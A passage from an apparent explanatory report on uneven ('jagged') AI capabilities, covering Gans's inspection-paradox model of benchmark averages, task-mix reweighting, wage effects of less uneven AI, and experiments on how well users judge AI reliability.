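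Mollick's example is slide presentations. Models had been able to summarise a book well for more than a year, but they had to build slides by writing code, and the results were dull. Then Google released Nano Banana Pro, an image generator that could draw legible text, and Google's NotebookLM began making each slide as a picture. The summarising was already good enough, and better image generation made it useful for presentations.

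The success rate of the whole task rises steadily with that of the weak step, so a sudden jump requires either a sudden fix to that step or a user with a threshold. If a manager will delegate the task only when it succeeds 90% of the time, the weak step has to reach about 94% before the manager sees any benefit, so improving that step from 50% to 90% would look to the manager like no progress.

A person can also take over the weak step. In one study that Mollick describes, GPT-4.1 took two days to reproduce and update twelve Cochrane reviews (thorough summaries of medical evidence), which would traditionally have taken about twelve work-years. The system could not open supplementary files or email researchers for unpublished data. Those limits caused less than 1% of the errors, but they meant that someone who understood the research still had to handle the exceptions.

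Some bottlenecks are outside the AI. A model may find promising drugs much faster than chemists do, but clinical trials still need patients, and the patients need time to respond. Better models would not remove that delay.

### The dispute over persistence

People mean different things when they predict that the unevenness will fade. Tomas Pueyo, whose view Mollick describes, accepts that AI may remain relatively bad at some tasks. But he argues that human ability is mostly fixed while AI keeps improving, so even AI's worst skills may eventually exceed ours. Gans's *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) proves that relative unevenness can survive as models grow, which is compatible with Pueyo's view because an uneven model could still outperform people at every task.

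Others expect AI to repair its own weaknesses by automating AI research. They can point to METR's assessment, as summarised by Mowshowitz, that AI's contribution to research probably accounts for most of Anthropic's recent acceleration. If they are right, gaps should close faster each year, soon including those in judgment and memory.

Toner agrees that AI may surpass people at most or all tasks in the long run, but she expects wide gaps to last in the meantime where success is hard to verify, where the context is hard to write down, where the work is physical, and where somebody is trying to make the system fail. A scientist who uses an AI system to analyse data has no such opponent, but if a shop uses one to handle refunds, some customers will try to talk it into paying them money they aren't owed.

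Mitchell gives more fundamental reasons to expect strange failures to last. She argues in The Yale Review that models learn by passively predicting text, whereas people seek out information and act on the world. She also quotes OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever as saying that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". On this view, fixing one odd failure would not remove the cause of the others, so new ones should keep appearing.

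Many failures once thought typical of AI have disappeared since 2023, most clearly arithmetic errors, but also garbled text in generated images. In an example from Toner's talk, a Gemini model running an online shop reported that the "publish" button was unresponsive, when the model had actually clicked in the wrong place. In the *TuringSpace* tests a year later, every click and drag by the leading models landed on target.

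Models have also surpassed people at some spatial judgments. *FlowBench* (2026) asked people and models questions about photographs, including whether objects were within a certain number of centimetres of each other. On questions of this kind, GPT-6 Astra scored 85.6% and people scored 71.3%, although they answered different subsets of the questions. Anyone who argues that models can't judge space because they have no bodies would have to explain that result.

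Other weaknesses remain. No model that Su and colleagues tested was good at counting objects in pictures, and the leading models still give inconsistent answers on *Humanity's First Exam*. METR found as recently as November 2026 that models' judgment lagged behind their coding. Mitchell writes that unhumanlike failures "have not gone away", which is true in general, though many specific failures no longer occur.

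Some failures have disappeared and new ones have appeared, but this doesn't show whether AI capabilities are becoming less uneven overall. Researchers often build new tests from questions that current models get wrong, so they will keep finding failures as long as any exist. Old tests can hide unevenness, because a model that gets nearly full marks looks more even than it is. This may have happened with the newer Gemini model. A better approach would be to test models every year on a random sample of ordinary tasks, rather than on tasks chosen for being easy or hard for AI.

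The evidence so far better supports Toner's view of the next few years, though Pueyo may still be right about the longer run. Individual weaknesses often disappear within a year or two, especially once AI companies work on them, but some have remained and people have discovered others. A customer who wrote a list of AI's weaknesses in 2023 would now be wrong about many of them.

### Would more even AI be good for workers?

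AI companies generally treat unevenness as a defect to remove. In *The Turing Valley*, the economists Ide and Talamàs (2026) find that what removing it would do to labour income depends on how people and machines combine their knowledge.

In their model, every problem has two dimensions, such as the legal and technical sides of a contract. A person or machine working alone solves a problem only if their knowledge at least matches its difficulty in both dimensions. The machine is better than people in one dimension and worse in the other. Firms can have machines attempt problems first, with people helping when the machines get stuck, or the reverse.

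Help can take two forms. In "superadditive" communication, the person and the machine can combine partial solutions, so the machine handles the technical side and the person the legal side. In "additive" communication, the helper is useful only if it can solve the whole problem alone. In both cases, labour income rises when the machine improves in its strong dimension. Improvement in its weak dimension, which would make it less jagged, always lowers labour income when the two can combine partial solutions. When they can't, such improvement may raise labour income, provided the machine is far enough ahead in its strong dimension.

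Invented numbers make the difference easier to see. Let difficulty in each dimension be spread evenly from 0 to 1, and let each request for help take up half a unit of the helper's time. The person's knowledge is 0.2 in the first dimension and 0.6 in the second. The machine's is 0.9 and 0.3, and its weak side then improves from 0.3 to 0.5. Ide and Talamàs's formulas give these wages, measured in solved problems per unit of a person's time:

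| What the two can do together | Wage before | Wage after |
|---|---|---|
| Combine partial solutions | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Use only whole solutions | 0.21 | 0.27 |

In the first row, the machine at first solves 0.9 × 0.3 = 27% of problems alone and 0.9 × 0.6 = 54% with a person's help. The person's help thus solves 27 of every 73 problems that the machine can't solve alone. After the improvement, the machine solves 45% alone, but the pair still solves 54%, so the person's help solves only 9 of every 55. Human help has become less valuable because the machine solves more problems alone.

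In the second row, the person earns more by working on problems and consulting the machine. The improvement raises their joint success rate from 33% to 47%. The machine's time also costs more, but this offsets only part of the gain.

These results depend on several assumptions. Machines are so plentiful that human time is always the scarce resource, and a machine's rental price equals what it could produce alone. Everyone who wants to work is employed. All people have the same knowledge, so the model can't show one group of workers losing while another gains. The price of output is fixed, so the value of legal advice, for example, can't fall when AI makes it abundant.

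The five-step task resembles the first row if a person takes over the weak step. That person's pay then depends partly on the machine doing the step badly, and may fall when an AI company fixes the problem. Ide and Talamàs point out that recent studies of human–AI teams typically do not distinguish between the two kinds of communication, so for most jobs nobody yet knows which row applies.

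## Why does an average score not tell a buyer whether a system will work?

Buyers have to choose a system before anyone knows which of its weaknesses will fade, and often their main evidence is a benchmark average. Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, has worked out how a perfectly accurate average can still lead a buyer to the wrong decision.

### A bridge with uneven spans

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* begins by comparing an AI system to a bridge. The pylons are tasks the system can do, and the planks between them sag more on longer spans. Suppose the spans alternate between 2 metres and 8 metres. An engineer who averages the spans gets 5 metres. But someone walking across spends 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span under their feet is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. If the walker's limit is 6 metres, the bridge looks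 safe by the engineer's average but not by the walker's.

Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. It also explains why people who turn up at a bus stop at random wait longer than half the average interval between buses. More of them arrive during the long intervals.

Both averages are correct, but the engineer's gives every span equal weight, while the walker's gives longer spans more weight. A benchmark is like the engineer's list if it tests every area of work equally, regardless of how much work each area contains.

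### The model

Gans then replaces the bridge with a line on which every point is a task. The correct answers follow a random walk along the line (a Brownian motion), so neighbouring tasks have similar answers and distant ones may not. The system has the correct answers at randomly placed points, on average λ per unit of length. For any task in between, it guesses by drawing a straight line between the nearest answers it has on either side. Under these assumptions, no other guess would be better.

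If those two known points are at a and b, the expected squared error on task x is

σ²(x) = (x − a)(b − x) / (b − a)

The error is zero at known points and largest in the middle of the gap between them, where it equals a quarter of the gap's length. The average error across the gap is a sixth of the gap's length.

The user's payoff from relying on the system for task x is

U(x) = 1 − σ²(x)/q

where zero is the payoff from doing the task without AI. The number q is the user's tolerance for error. It is high when mistakes are cheap or easy to catch, and low when they are expensive. A task is worth delegating only if its error is below q.

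The average gap between known points is 1/λ, but the gap around a typical task averages 2/λ, because the next known point is on average 1/λ away in each direction. This is the inspection paradox again. The error averages a sixth of the gap, so the average error users experience is 1/(3λ).

Blind adoption means relying on a system for all tasks without knowing its reliability on each. Here it is worthwhile only if q ≥ 1/(3λ). Gans combines q and λ in an index, R = 3λq. The value of blind adoption per task is then 1 − 1/R, which is zero when R is 1.

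Suppose a system has λ = 2 and a user tolerates an error of q = 0.1. The expected error is 1/6, or about 0.17, which is well above that tolerance. The ratio of tolerance to expected error, R, is 0.6, so blind use is worth 1 − 1/0.6 ≈ −0.67 per task and the user should refuse the system.

A benchmark with one question per gap would measure an average error of 1/12, half of what users experience, and put the value of blind use at about +0.17. A manager who trusted the benchmark would buy the system, and the staff would then lose an average of 0.67 per task. Some staff might use it anyway, because delegating saves them effort while the organisation bears the consequences of the mistakes.

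### What it is worth to see the weak spots

Now suppose the same user can see σ²(x) before deciding whether to delegate each task, which Gans calls perfect calibration. In gaps shorter than 0.4, every task is safe to delegate because even the largest error, in the middle, is below 0.1. In a gap of length 1, the average around a task in this example, only tasks within about 0.11 of either end are safe. The user delegates about 41% of tasks and gains an average of 0.21 per task, counting tasks done without AI as zero, so the system is now worth having even though it has not improved.

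Gans's formulas give these results for the same user as the density of known points increases:

| Density λ | R | Average error | Value of blind use | Value when the user can see reliability | Share of tasks delegated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.167 | −0.67 | +0.21 | 41% |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.111 | −0.11 | +0.31 | 57% |
| 4 | 1.2 | 0.083 | +0.17 | +0.39 | 69% |
| 8 | 2.4 | 0.042 | +0.58 | +0.61 | 92% |

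Improving a system from λ = 2 to λ = 3 does not help a user who can't see local reliability, because that user should refuse both systems, but a user who can see it gains 0.10 per task. At λ = 8, there is so little left to avoid that seeing the weak spots adds only 0.03.

These figures also help a firm decide whether to make staff check the system's reliability on each task. Gans's condition is that checking must cost less than the difference between the two value columns, which is 0.88 in the first row. That comparison assumes the firm would otherwise use the system blindly. The firm could also decline to buy, and compared with that, checking is worth at most 0.21. If checking cost 0.50 per task, it would be better than blind use but worse than having no AI. Compared with the better of those two alternatives, seeing reliability is most valuable when R is close to 1, where the system is almost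 good enough to trust blindly.

Nobody can observe σ²(x) directly, so real systems need a substitute. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) gives each model a reliability level for each type of task, so a firm that needs 90% reliability can rule out the models that fall short. But users can't tell from that level which particular answers to distrust. The model's confidence may not help either. Bhatia's puzzle-playing network, for example, was just as confident when it was wrong.

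Many products also offer a slower "reasoning" mode that costs more per task. Gans treats it as a second, imperfect estimate of the answer, which limits how large the error can get. Suppose the user's tolerance is still 0.1, reasoning costs 0.2 per task, and the second estimate has an error of 0.1. The user should then choose the fast mode if its error is below about 0.06, reasoning if that error is between 0.06 and 0.4, and no AI if it is above 0.4. To follow this rule, the user must also know which tasks are uncertain, so a reasoning mode is worth more to a user who can see how reliable the AI is on each task.

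### Why a better model can be just as uneven

If the builders put a new pylon in the middle of every span, the spans become 1 metre and 4 metres. The walker's average falls from 6.8 metres to 3.4, but the walker still spends 80% of the distance on the longer spans. Likewise, doubling λ in the model halves the average error, but the gap around a typical task is still twice the average gap. Users see fewer failures, but those failures still cluster in the widest gaps.

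Placing the known points more evenly would help in a different way. For any pattern of gaps, the average error users experience is

(1 + CV²) / (6λ)

where CV is the standard deviation of the gap lengths divided by their mean. Randomly placed points have a CV of 1, and evenly spaced points have a CV of 0. In the worked case, spacing the existing points evenly would cut the average error from 1/6 to 1/12, as much as doubling their number would.

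A developer who could add only one pylon to the original bridge should therefore put it in the long span. Splitting the 8-metre span leaves spans of 2, 4 and 4 metres and lowers the walker's average to 3.6 metres. Splitting the 2-metre span leaves spans of 1, 1 and 8 metres, and the walker's average is still 6.6 metres. The engineer's average falls from 5 metres to 3.3 in both cases, so a developer judged on it has no reason to choose the useful repair and may choose the other one if it is cheaper.

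*Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) models this incentive. In the model, a benchmark designer decides how much each question counts, and an AI lab then decides what to improve. Weighting every question equally is generally not the best choice. A question should count for more if the skill it tests is valuable to society, if the lab can improve that skill easily, and if the score isn't too noisy. For one widely used set of benchmarks, the paper measures social value by which work tasks 1,500 workers wanted AI to take over or assist with. By that standard, none of the mathematics benchmarks were among the best choices. Workers' wishes leave out what customers and scientists want, as the paper acknowledges, and different values would give different weights.

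The same problem affects how developers train models. *Training AI for When Humans Will Use It* (Bryan and Gans, 2026) finds that maximising a model's overall accuracy is generally not the best aim when people combine its predictions with their own checks and other information. Accuracy on tasks people would never hand over to the model adds nothing to its value.

If large errors harm a buyer disproportionately more than small ones, that buyer may do better with a system that has a worse average score but fewer extreme failures. A firm drafting contracts and a firm drafting social media posts could therefore sensibly choose differently between the same two systems.

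### Learning where a system works

Without a good signal, users have to learn from experience which tasks a system does well. Gans models a user who tests one task at a time, always picking the one whose reliability is most uncertain, and who assumes that similar tasks are about equally reliable. After t tests, the largest remaining uncertainty is at most proportional to γₜ/t, where γₜ is the most the user could learn from t tests about reliability across all tasks.

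This bound falls more slowly when tasks can differ in more ways. If reliability changes abruptly from task to task, halving the bound takes about four times as many tests when tasks differ in one respect, and about 2,000 times as many when they differ in ten. So a user can learn fairly quickly how reliable a system is at a narrow job with standard templates, but may never learn how reliable it is across the full range of things people ask a chatbot.

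Gans calls this result a "speed limit on mastery", which is misleading because the theorem puts an upper bound on the remaining uncertainty. It therefore guarantees a minimum rate of learning and doesn't rule out a faster one. A simpler reason to expect slow learning is the number of possible tasks. If tasks differ in six respects, each with ten levels, there are a million combinations, and testing one may reveal little about very different ones.

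People can learn much faster when there is less to learn. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), quiz teams choosing between AI systems that disagreed picked the right answer 27.1% of the time at first and 75.0% after several rounds.

What users learn from experience also depends on the quality of the feedback they get. Gans assumes that users' observations are noisy but right on average. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) assumes instead that users find out whether an answer is right only when they verify it, and that unverified answers tend to look better than they are. If that is closer to what happens in offices, more experience could make users overconfident.

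The shop from the earlier sections could also make the opposite mistake. Suppose it tries a model on refunds, gets bad results and stops. The next version may handle refunds well, but the shop will not find out, because it only gets feedback on the work it delegates. Gans calls this an abstention trap. It explains how a capability overhang, meaning useful things a model can do that nobody yet uses it for, could persist even with careful users. The remedy is to retest old failures occasionally, ideally on cases where a mistake would do little harm.

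### When the test and the work differ

Metz quotes Gans as saying that with jagged AI "the problems can come from anywhere". That is true of the model described so far, where the gaps lie at random. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026), apparently a revised version of the same working paper, presents the problem in a form that buyers can measure. Each organisation's mix of tasks differs from the benchmark's, and the system does worse at work than on the benchmark when the organisation's most frequent tasks are the ones the system handles worst.

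Some invented numbers show how large the difference can be. System A gets 2% of routine queries wrong, 5% of account changes and 20% of disputed refunds. System B gets 10% of each wrong. The benchmark weights the three types equally, but one firm deals mostly with disputes and another mostly with routine queries.

| Mix of routine queries, account changes and disputes | System A's error rate | System B's error rate |
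|---|---|---|
| Benchmark: equal shares | 9% | 10% |
| First firm: 10%, 20%, 70% | 15.2% | 10% |
| Second firm: 70%, 20%, 10% | 4.4% | 10% |

System A has the better benchmark score, and the second firm should buy it, but the first firm should prefer System B. If neither firm can accept an error rate above 8%, both would reject System A if they relied on the benchmark, even though it would suit the second firm well.

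The difference between an organisation's error rate and the benchmark's is

Σ (wᵢ − bᵢ) × eᵢ

where wᵢ is the share of task type i in the organisation's work, bᵢ is its share of the benchmark and eᵢ is the system's error rate on it. The whole mix matters, and not just the commonest task. A firm with 48% routine queries, 5% account changes and 47% disputes would have an error rate of 10.6% with System A, worse than the benchmark's 9%, although its commonest task is the one System A does best.

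A buyer who knows the error rate for each type can also choose which work to hand over. If the first firm keeps disputes for its staff and gives System A the other 30% of its work, the error rate on that work is 4%. This is a coarse form of calibrated use, since the firm only has to know each task's type.

Error rates still don't measure how much each error costs the firm. In the second firm, disputes are a tenth of the work but account for 45% of System A's errors. If a mishandled dispute costs much more than a misdirected query, the 4.4% error rate makes the system look safer than it is.

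### Auditing the work and reporting by category

In Gans's analysis, a buyer decides whether to audit its own mix of tasks before committing to a system. A basic audit takes little work. If a firm sorts 200 randomly chosen past jobs into types, it will usually estimate each type's share to within about seven percentage points, which is enough to tell the two firms in the example apart. Measuring the error rates takes more work, because at a 2% error rate, 200 test cases would produce only about four errors, too few for a precise estimate.

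Data from other organisations is a poor substitute for an audit. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, show that conversation logs from AI platforms reflect who uses the platform as well as what AI can do. When they estimated AI's effect on employment, changing only the platform the data came from changed the estimate by a factor of 1.9. Even within a single vendor, data from the consumer and business channels gave estimates with opposite signs.

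Some companies build their own tests. Fortune (2025) advises firms to start with real customer queries and documents, and to write artificial test cases where real data is scarce or sensitive. Its example is the software company Salesforce, which built an internal benchmark for its customer-management business.

Buyers can reweight the scores themselves only if vendors publish them separately. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, covers 57 subjects, but an overall accuracy figure doesn't show which ones a model is bad at. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) points out the same problem in facial recognition, where good average scores hid worse performance for some groups of people.

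Gans therefore wants providers to report performance by task category. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* also proposes a short reporting template. Testers would keep the average but add a measure of spread, such as the score on the worst tenth of categories. They would also publish averages reweighted for a few typical settings, such as office work or coding, and report rare but serious failures separately.

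Reweighting can't produce a score for work that nobody has tested. *Toward agent benchmarks that reflect human work* reports a comparison of agent benchmarks in which the broadest, GDPval, covered 47.8% of work activities, and all of them together covered 56.5%. For much of the remaining work, a buyer would have no published result to reweight.

Categories can also be too broad. A single score for "picture questions" would have hidden how GPT-6.2 Astra's errors on *Humanity's First Exam* clustered in a few families of questions. Narrower categories reveal more but leave fewer test cases in each, so the scores become less precise. The refund requests in a vendor's tests may be simpler than the ones the shop receives. Scores by category give a buyer a better estimate of local reliability, but they are still averages.

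### How much depends on the assumptions

The claim that users meet twice as much error as the benchmark shows assumes that the benchmark has one question per gap. Testers can't arrange that, because nobody knows where the gaps are. If they drew their questions at random from the tasks people actually bring, the benchmark would show the error that users experience. A test made of questions that models find hard, such as *Humanity's Last Exam*, could make a system look worse than it will be at work. A buyer therefore has to ask how the testers chose the questions.

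The factor of two also depends on coverage being random, but AI companies choose much of their training data deliberately. The factor will be smaller if they look for weak areas and fix them, and larger if they concentrate on a few areas and neglect others, because the gaps will then vary more than random ones do. For some patterns with a few enormous gaps, the experienced average has no upper limit, and R is no longer informative.

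Real tasks differ along many dimensions, not just one, and this matters more than Gans suggests. With more dimensions, each known point has a region of tasks around it instead of a gap on either side. Gans shows in an appendix that a random task is still more likely to fall in a large region. But if the points lie at random, this effect weakens as dimensions are added. The region containing a random task is on average 1.5 times the mean region size in one dimension, about 1.28 times in two and about 1.18 times in three. *On the volume of the zero cell* (2012) discusses research by Alishahi and Sharifitabar on very high dimensions, where the regions become almost equal in size. If tasks differ in hundreds of ways, random coverage would produce hardly any inspection paradox. Large weak areas would then have to come from systematic causes, such as training that favours code. This makes the later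 version's emphasis on types of task more convincing.

The assumption that the system interpolates optimally is also doubtful. It implies that a system is reliable near anything it has learned, but Bhatia's network could not finish a nearly solved puzzle. It also implies that new knowledge never makes the system worse at any task. If a real update does make the system worse at some tasks, users who rely on their past experience with it could be in danger, not just missing out on improvements.

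Users can change a task by rephrasing the request, splitting it up or adding context until it resembles something the system does well, and Gans's account of learning allows for this. An organisation's mix of tasks may also shift after adoption, as staff hand over some kinds of work and keep others. If it does, the firm will need to measure the share of each kind of task again rather than rely on an audit done before the purchase.

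Easy checking would remove much of the problem. A programmer who can run a full set of tests on a piece of code doesn't need to know in advance how reliable the system is on that task. In the model, easy checking means a high q, which can make blind adoption worthwhile even with large errors. But according to Murray, writing for MIT Sloan, AI can now produce work faster than people can verify it, and code often ships without a thorough review.

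The task-mix calculation works for any system whose error rates are reasonably stable within each category, provided the buyer knows the categories and the mix. It doesn't require random gaps or optimal interpolation. Neither does the claim that free, accurate information about local reliability can't make a sensible user worse off, since the user can ignore it. The values of −0.67 and +0.21, and the claim that relative unevenness stays constant as AI systems improve, depend much more on the details of the model.

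Existing evidence doesn't test Gans's model well. Naam found that agents managed far shorter jobs in real research work than benchmarks implied, which is the direction Gans would predict for an unfavourable mix of tasks. But missing context or differences in how people judged success could also have caused this gap.

A better test would take random samples of real jobs from several firms, sort them into the same categories as a benchmark, and run the same system on both. If the benchmark scores, reweighted to match each firm's mix of tasks, predicted its error rate, task mix would be the main problem. If large differences remained, they would come from variation within the categories or from the firms' circumstances, and published category scores would help buyers less than Gans hopes. Repeating the test with several generations of AI models would show whether relative unevenness stays constant.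 Researchers could also give a randomly chosen half of a firm's staff accurate reliability estimates for each task. If the model is right, the estimates would help most with systems that are barely worth using without them, and very little with the best systems.

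## How do users judge what an AI system can do, and where do they go wrong?

Workers rarely receive accurate estimates of how reliable an AI system is on each task, so they judge it by the answers they have seen from it and by what they would expect of a person who gave the same answers. Calibration is the match between how reliable a user thinks a system is on a task and how reliable it is. Experiments have found poor calibration even among people who know their own work very well, and some users trust AI too little while others trust it too much.

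### A case built to mislead GPT-4

The phrase "jagged technological frontier" comes from a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants from Boston Consulting Group. Dell'Acqua, Mollick and colleagues published the full results in *Organization Science* in March 2026, as *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. Each consultant first did a task without AI as a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned the consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and an "overview", a set of videos and documents on how to use it effectively. Their results could affect their annual bonuses, so the consultants had a reason to try.

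About half of them, 385 people, worked through up to 18 tasks on developing a new shoe for a neglected market. The tasks included thinking of ideas, dividing the market into segments and drafting a press release. The researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 could do this sort of work. Consultants with AI completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster. Graders who did not know who had used AI gave an average of 4.4 out of 10 to work done without it, 5.7 to work done with GPT-4 and 5.9 to work by the group with the overview. Quality rose by about 32% on average, and the consultants who had done worst on the baseline task gained most.

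The other 373 consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most growth potential. They received a spreadsheet that seemed to contain everything they needed, but notes from interviews with company insiders included details that changed the answer. GPT-4 tended to miss those details when consultants gave it only the instructions and the files.

| Brand case | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and overview |
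|---|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Average time taken | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Coherence of the argument, out of 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

The group that had received the overview did worst. Its difference from the other AI group is significant only at the 10% level, so the evidence that the training did harm is weak. But the training clearly didn't protect people from a wrong answer, although it slightly improved their work on the shoe tasks. The trained group also spent about five minutes less on the case than the consultants who had GPT-4 alone. They may have learned how to get more out of GPT-4 but not how to notice when it was wrong. Brief training in prompting may therefore make people rely on AI more without helping them judge when to trust it.

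The graders who scored coherence did not know which brand was correct. They preferred the arguments written with AI, even among the wrong recommendations. A manager who took a well-argued memo as a sign of careful analysis would have been misled.

The researchers used only one case of this kind and designed it to make GPT-4 fail, so the results don't show how often consultants face such problems. A current model might well solve it. The researchers chose the shoe tasks because GPT-4 could do them, so the gains on those tasks don't measure AI's average effect on consulting work either.

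The case is still useful evidence about people. Most consultants could solve it unaided, so at least 16% of those who would have been right on their own must have gone wrong with GPT-4, and at least 29% with GPT-4 and the overview. They were specialists working on a familiar kind of problem, and they were free to ignore the AI. Users of a newer model would face different failures but would have to notice them in the same way. Most consultants with AI still got the right answer, which suggests that many overruled GPT-4.

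### What people infer from a single answer

The consultants could compare GPT-4's recommendation with the evidence in front of them, but someone deciding whether to use AI for a new kind of task has to guess from its performance on other tasks. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studied such guesses. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly, then saw its answer to a different question and gave a new estimate. The survey collected 18,972 examples, with questions from 79 benchmark tasks in subjects such as law, mathematics and logic.

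For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, the answer to one did not change people's expectations about the other, so the researchers trained a small language model to find pairs where it would. The model predicted that a wrong answer would change a person's belief 46% of the time on average, and a right answer 32% of the time, so errors seem to change expectations more often than successes do. Some of people's inferences were wrong. For example, people who saw the model Llama-2 work out an economic quantity became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, but it got the arithmetic question wrong.

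Because of such inferences, a more capable model can have a higher error rate in use. In an example from the paper, one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not simpler single-variable calculus. Users soon learn to give the weaker model only arithmetic, and it gets everything right. If they assume the stronger model can do all mathematics and give it the three kinds of problem equally often, a third of its answers will be wrong. It still solves more problems in total, so whether users are worse off depends on how harmful the errors are.

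Vafa and colleagues found signs of this in eight real models. They used the small model to predict people's expectations, then scored how well these matched each model's answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569, if people relied on a model whenever they thought it more likely to be right than wrong. It scored lowest, at 0.379, if mistakes were so serious that people should rely on a model only when they were 99% sure. Because the highest score in that setting was just 0.392 and the expectations were predicted, the result only hints that more capable models can invite too much trust.

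Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, attribute such mistakes to human projection, the assumption that what is hard for humans is also hard for AI. In a person, failing an easy problem is a reasonable sign of low ability, and solving a hard one is a reasonable sign of high ability. The same inferences can be wrong for an AI if different problems are hard for it.

Some invented numbers show how. Suppose that strong students solve 99% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, while weak students solve 80% and 10%. Suppose also that a strong AI system solves 90% of problems and a weak one 60%, however hard people find them. An observer who starts with even odds should draw these conclusions from a single answer:

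| Observation | Chance that a student is strong | Chance that an AI system is strong |
|---|---|---|
| Fails an easy problem | 5% | 20% |
| Fails a hard problem | 31% | 20% |
| Solves an easy problem | 55% | 60% |
| Solves a hard problem | 86% | 60% |

Someone who judges an AI system as they would a student will trust it too little after one silly error (5% instead of 20%) and too much after one brilliant answer (86% instead of 60%).

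To test whether people do this, Dreyfuss and Raux used 414 mathematics problems from an international school test. ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) solved 82% of them and people solved 67%, but ChatGPT's success was not correlated with how hard people found a problem. They asked 222 participants to predict how a randomly chosen person would do and 911 to predict how ChatGPT would do. Participants expected ChatGPT to do worse on problems that people find hard. Their predictions of its success fell with difficulty about half as steeply as the predictions for people, but should not have fallen at all. As the theory predicts, participants lost more confidence in ChatGPT when it failed an easy problem than when it failed a hard one, and gained more when it solved a hard problem than when it solved an easy one.

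The researchers also ran a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy and parenting. They showed 905 current or expectant parents some of its real mistakes. All the answers were equally useless, but some were mistakes a person might have made. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, for example, advice on where to install one is a more understandable mistake than advice on baby food. Afterwards, 49% of the parents who had seen understandable mistakes chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 39% of those who had seen strange ones. Later use differed in the same direction (3.3% against 1.3%), but those percentages represent only about 15 and 6 people. Most of Dewey's answers were very useful, so the strange mistakes drove some parents away from a good product.

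### Newer experiments

An experiment only partly confirmed this. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. The tool failed one, three or five times, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. They bid less after seeing more errors. But those who had seen errors on easy diagrams bid only a cent or two less than those who had seen errors on hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance. In a questionnaire, however, errors on easy diagrams lowered participants' general expectations of AI more than errors on hard ones did.

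The study's design may explain some of the disagreement. Participants saw the diagrams in order of difficulty and then a summary of the results, so they could learn the tool's pattern of errors and had less need to guess it from what humans find difficult. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept a pattern very unlike a human's as long as it is clear, as they do with calculators.

Most AI products handle several kinds of work, and users carry opinions formed on one kind over to the next. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reports a study in which 240 people used one AI assistant to check grammar, plan trips and answer questions about pictures. The assistant's accuracy differed between the three tasks. Participants whose estimate of its accuracy was ten points higher at the end of one task began the next with an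 estimate three to four points higher. This may be rational, because systems that are good at one thing are often good at others. But participants also adjusted their estimates only about half as far as the evidence justified. If a run of good answers should have raised an estimate from 50% to 70%, it would typically have reached about 60%.

Neither experiment used a leading model. Anthis and colleagues introduced the errors themselves, and Biswas and colleagues scripted the assistant's answers. The experiments tested how people reason about AI, which may change little from one model to the next, but not how far that reasoning misleads them about current systems. That depends on how closely the tasks that are hard for AI match those that are hard for people. METR's time horizon works because models fail more often on software tasks that take people longer, so human difficulty is a useful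 guide there. It would be a poor guide for someone who assumed that a model able to prove a theorem could also count mugs.

### Developers who felt faster than they were

Even after finishing their work, users can misjudge how much AI helped them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which METR tested this with 16 experienced programmers. They had worked on the large open-source projects in the study for an average of five years. The programmers supplied 246 real tasks, averaging about two hours each, and METR randomly decided which tasks they could use AI for. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

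| Forecast, estimate or measurement | Change in time per task when AI is allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | −20% |
| Measured in early 2025 | +19% |

For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the developers expected to need 76 minutes with it and afterwards believed they had needed about 80, but the measured effect implies 119. They predicted reasonably well which tasks would take longest, so their mistake was specific to the effect of AI.

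They could also choose not to use AI on any task where they thought it wouldn't help. If they had known where it saved time, and had cared only about speed, having the option should not have slowed them down. Some said working with AI took less effort, so they may have accepted a slower pace, but that wouldn't explain why they thought they were faster. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output. They also reported that the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about their projects.

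The size of the slowdown is uncertain because the study had only 16 developers. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reanalyses METR's data and gets almost the same central estimate, but with a range from −0.2% to +41.6%, so it can't quite rule out that AI had no effect. A different way of averaging gives 24% more hours in total. If the true figure were −0.2%, AI would have made almost no difference, yet the developers thought it had saved them a fifth of their time. The evidence that they misjudged its effect is therefore stronger than the evidence that it slowed them down.

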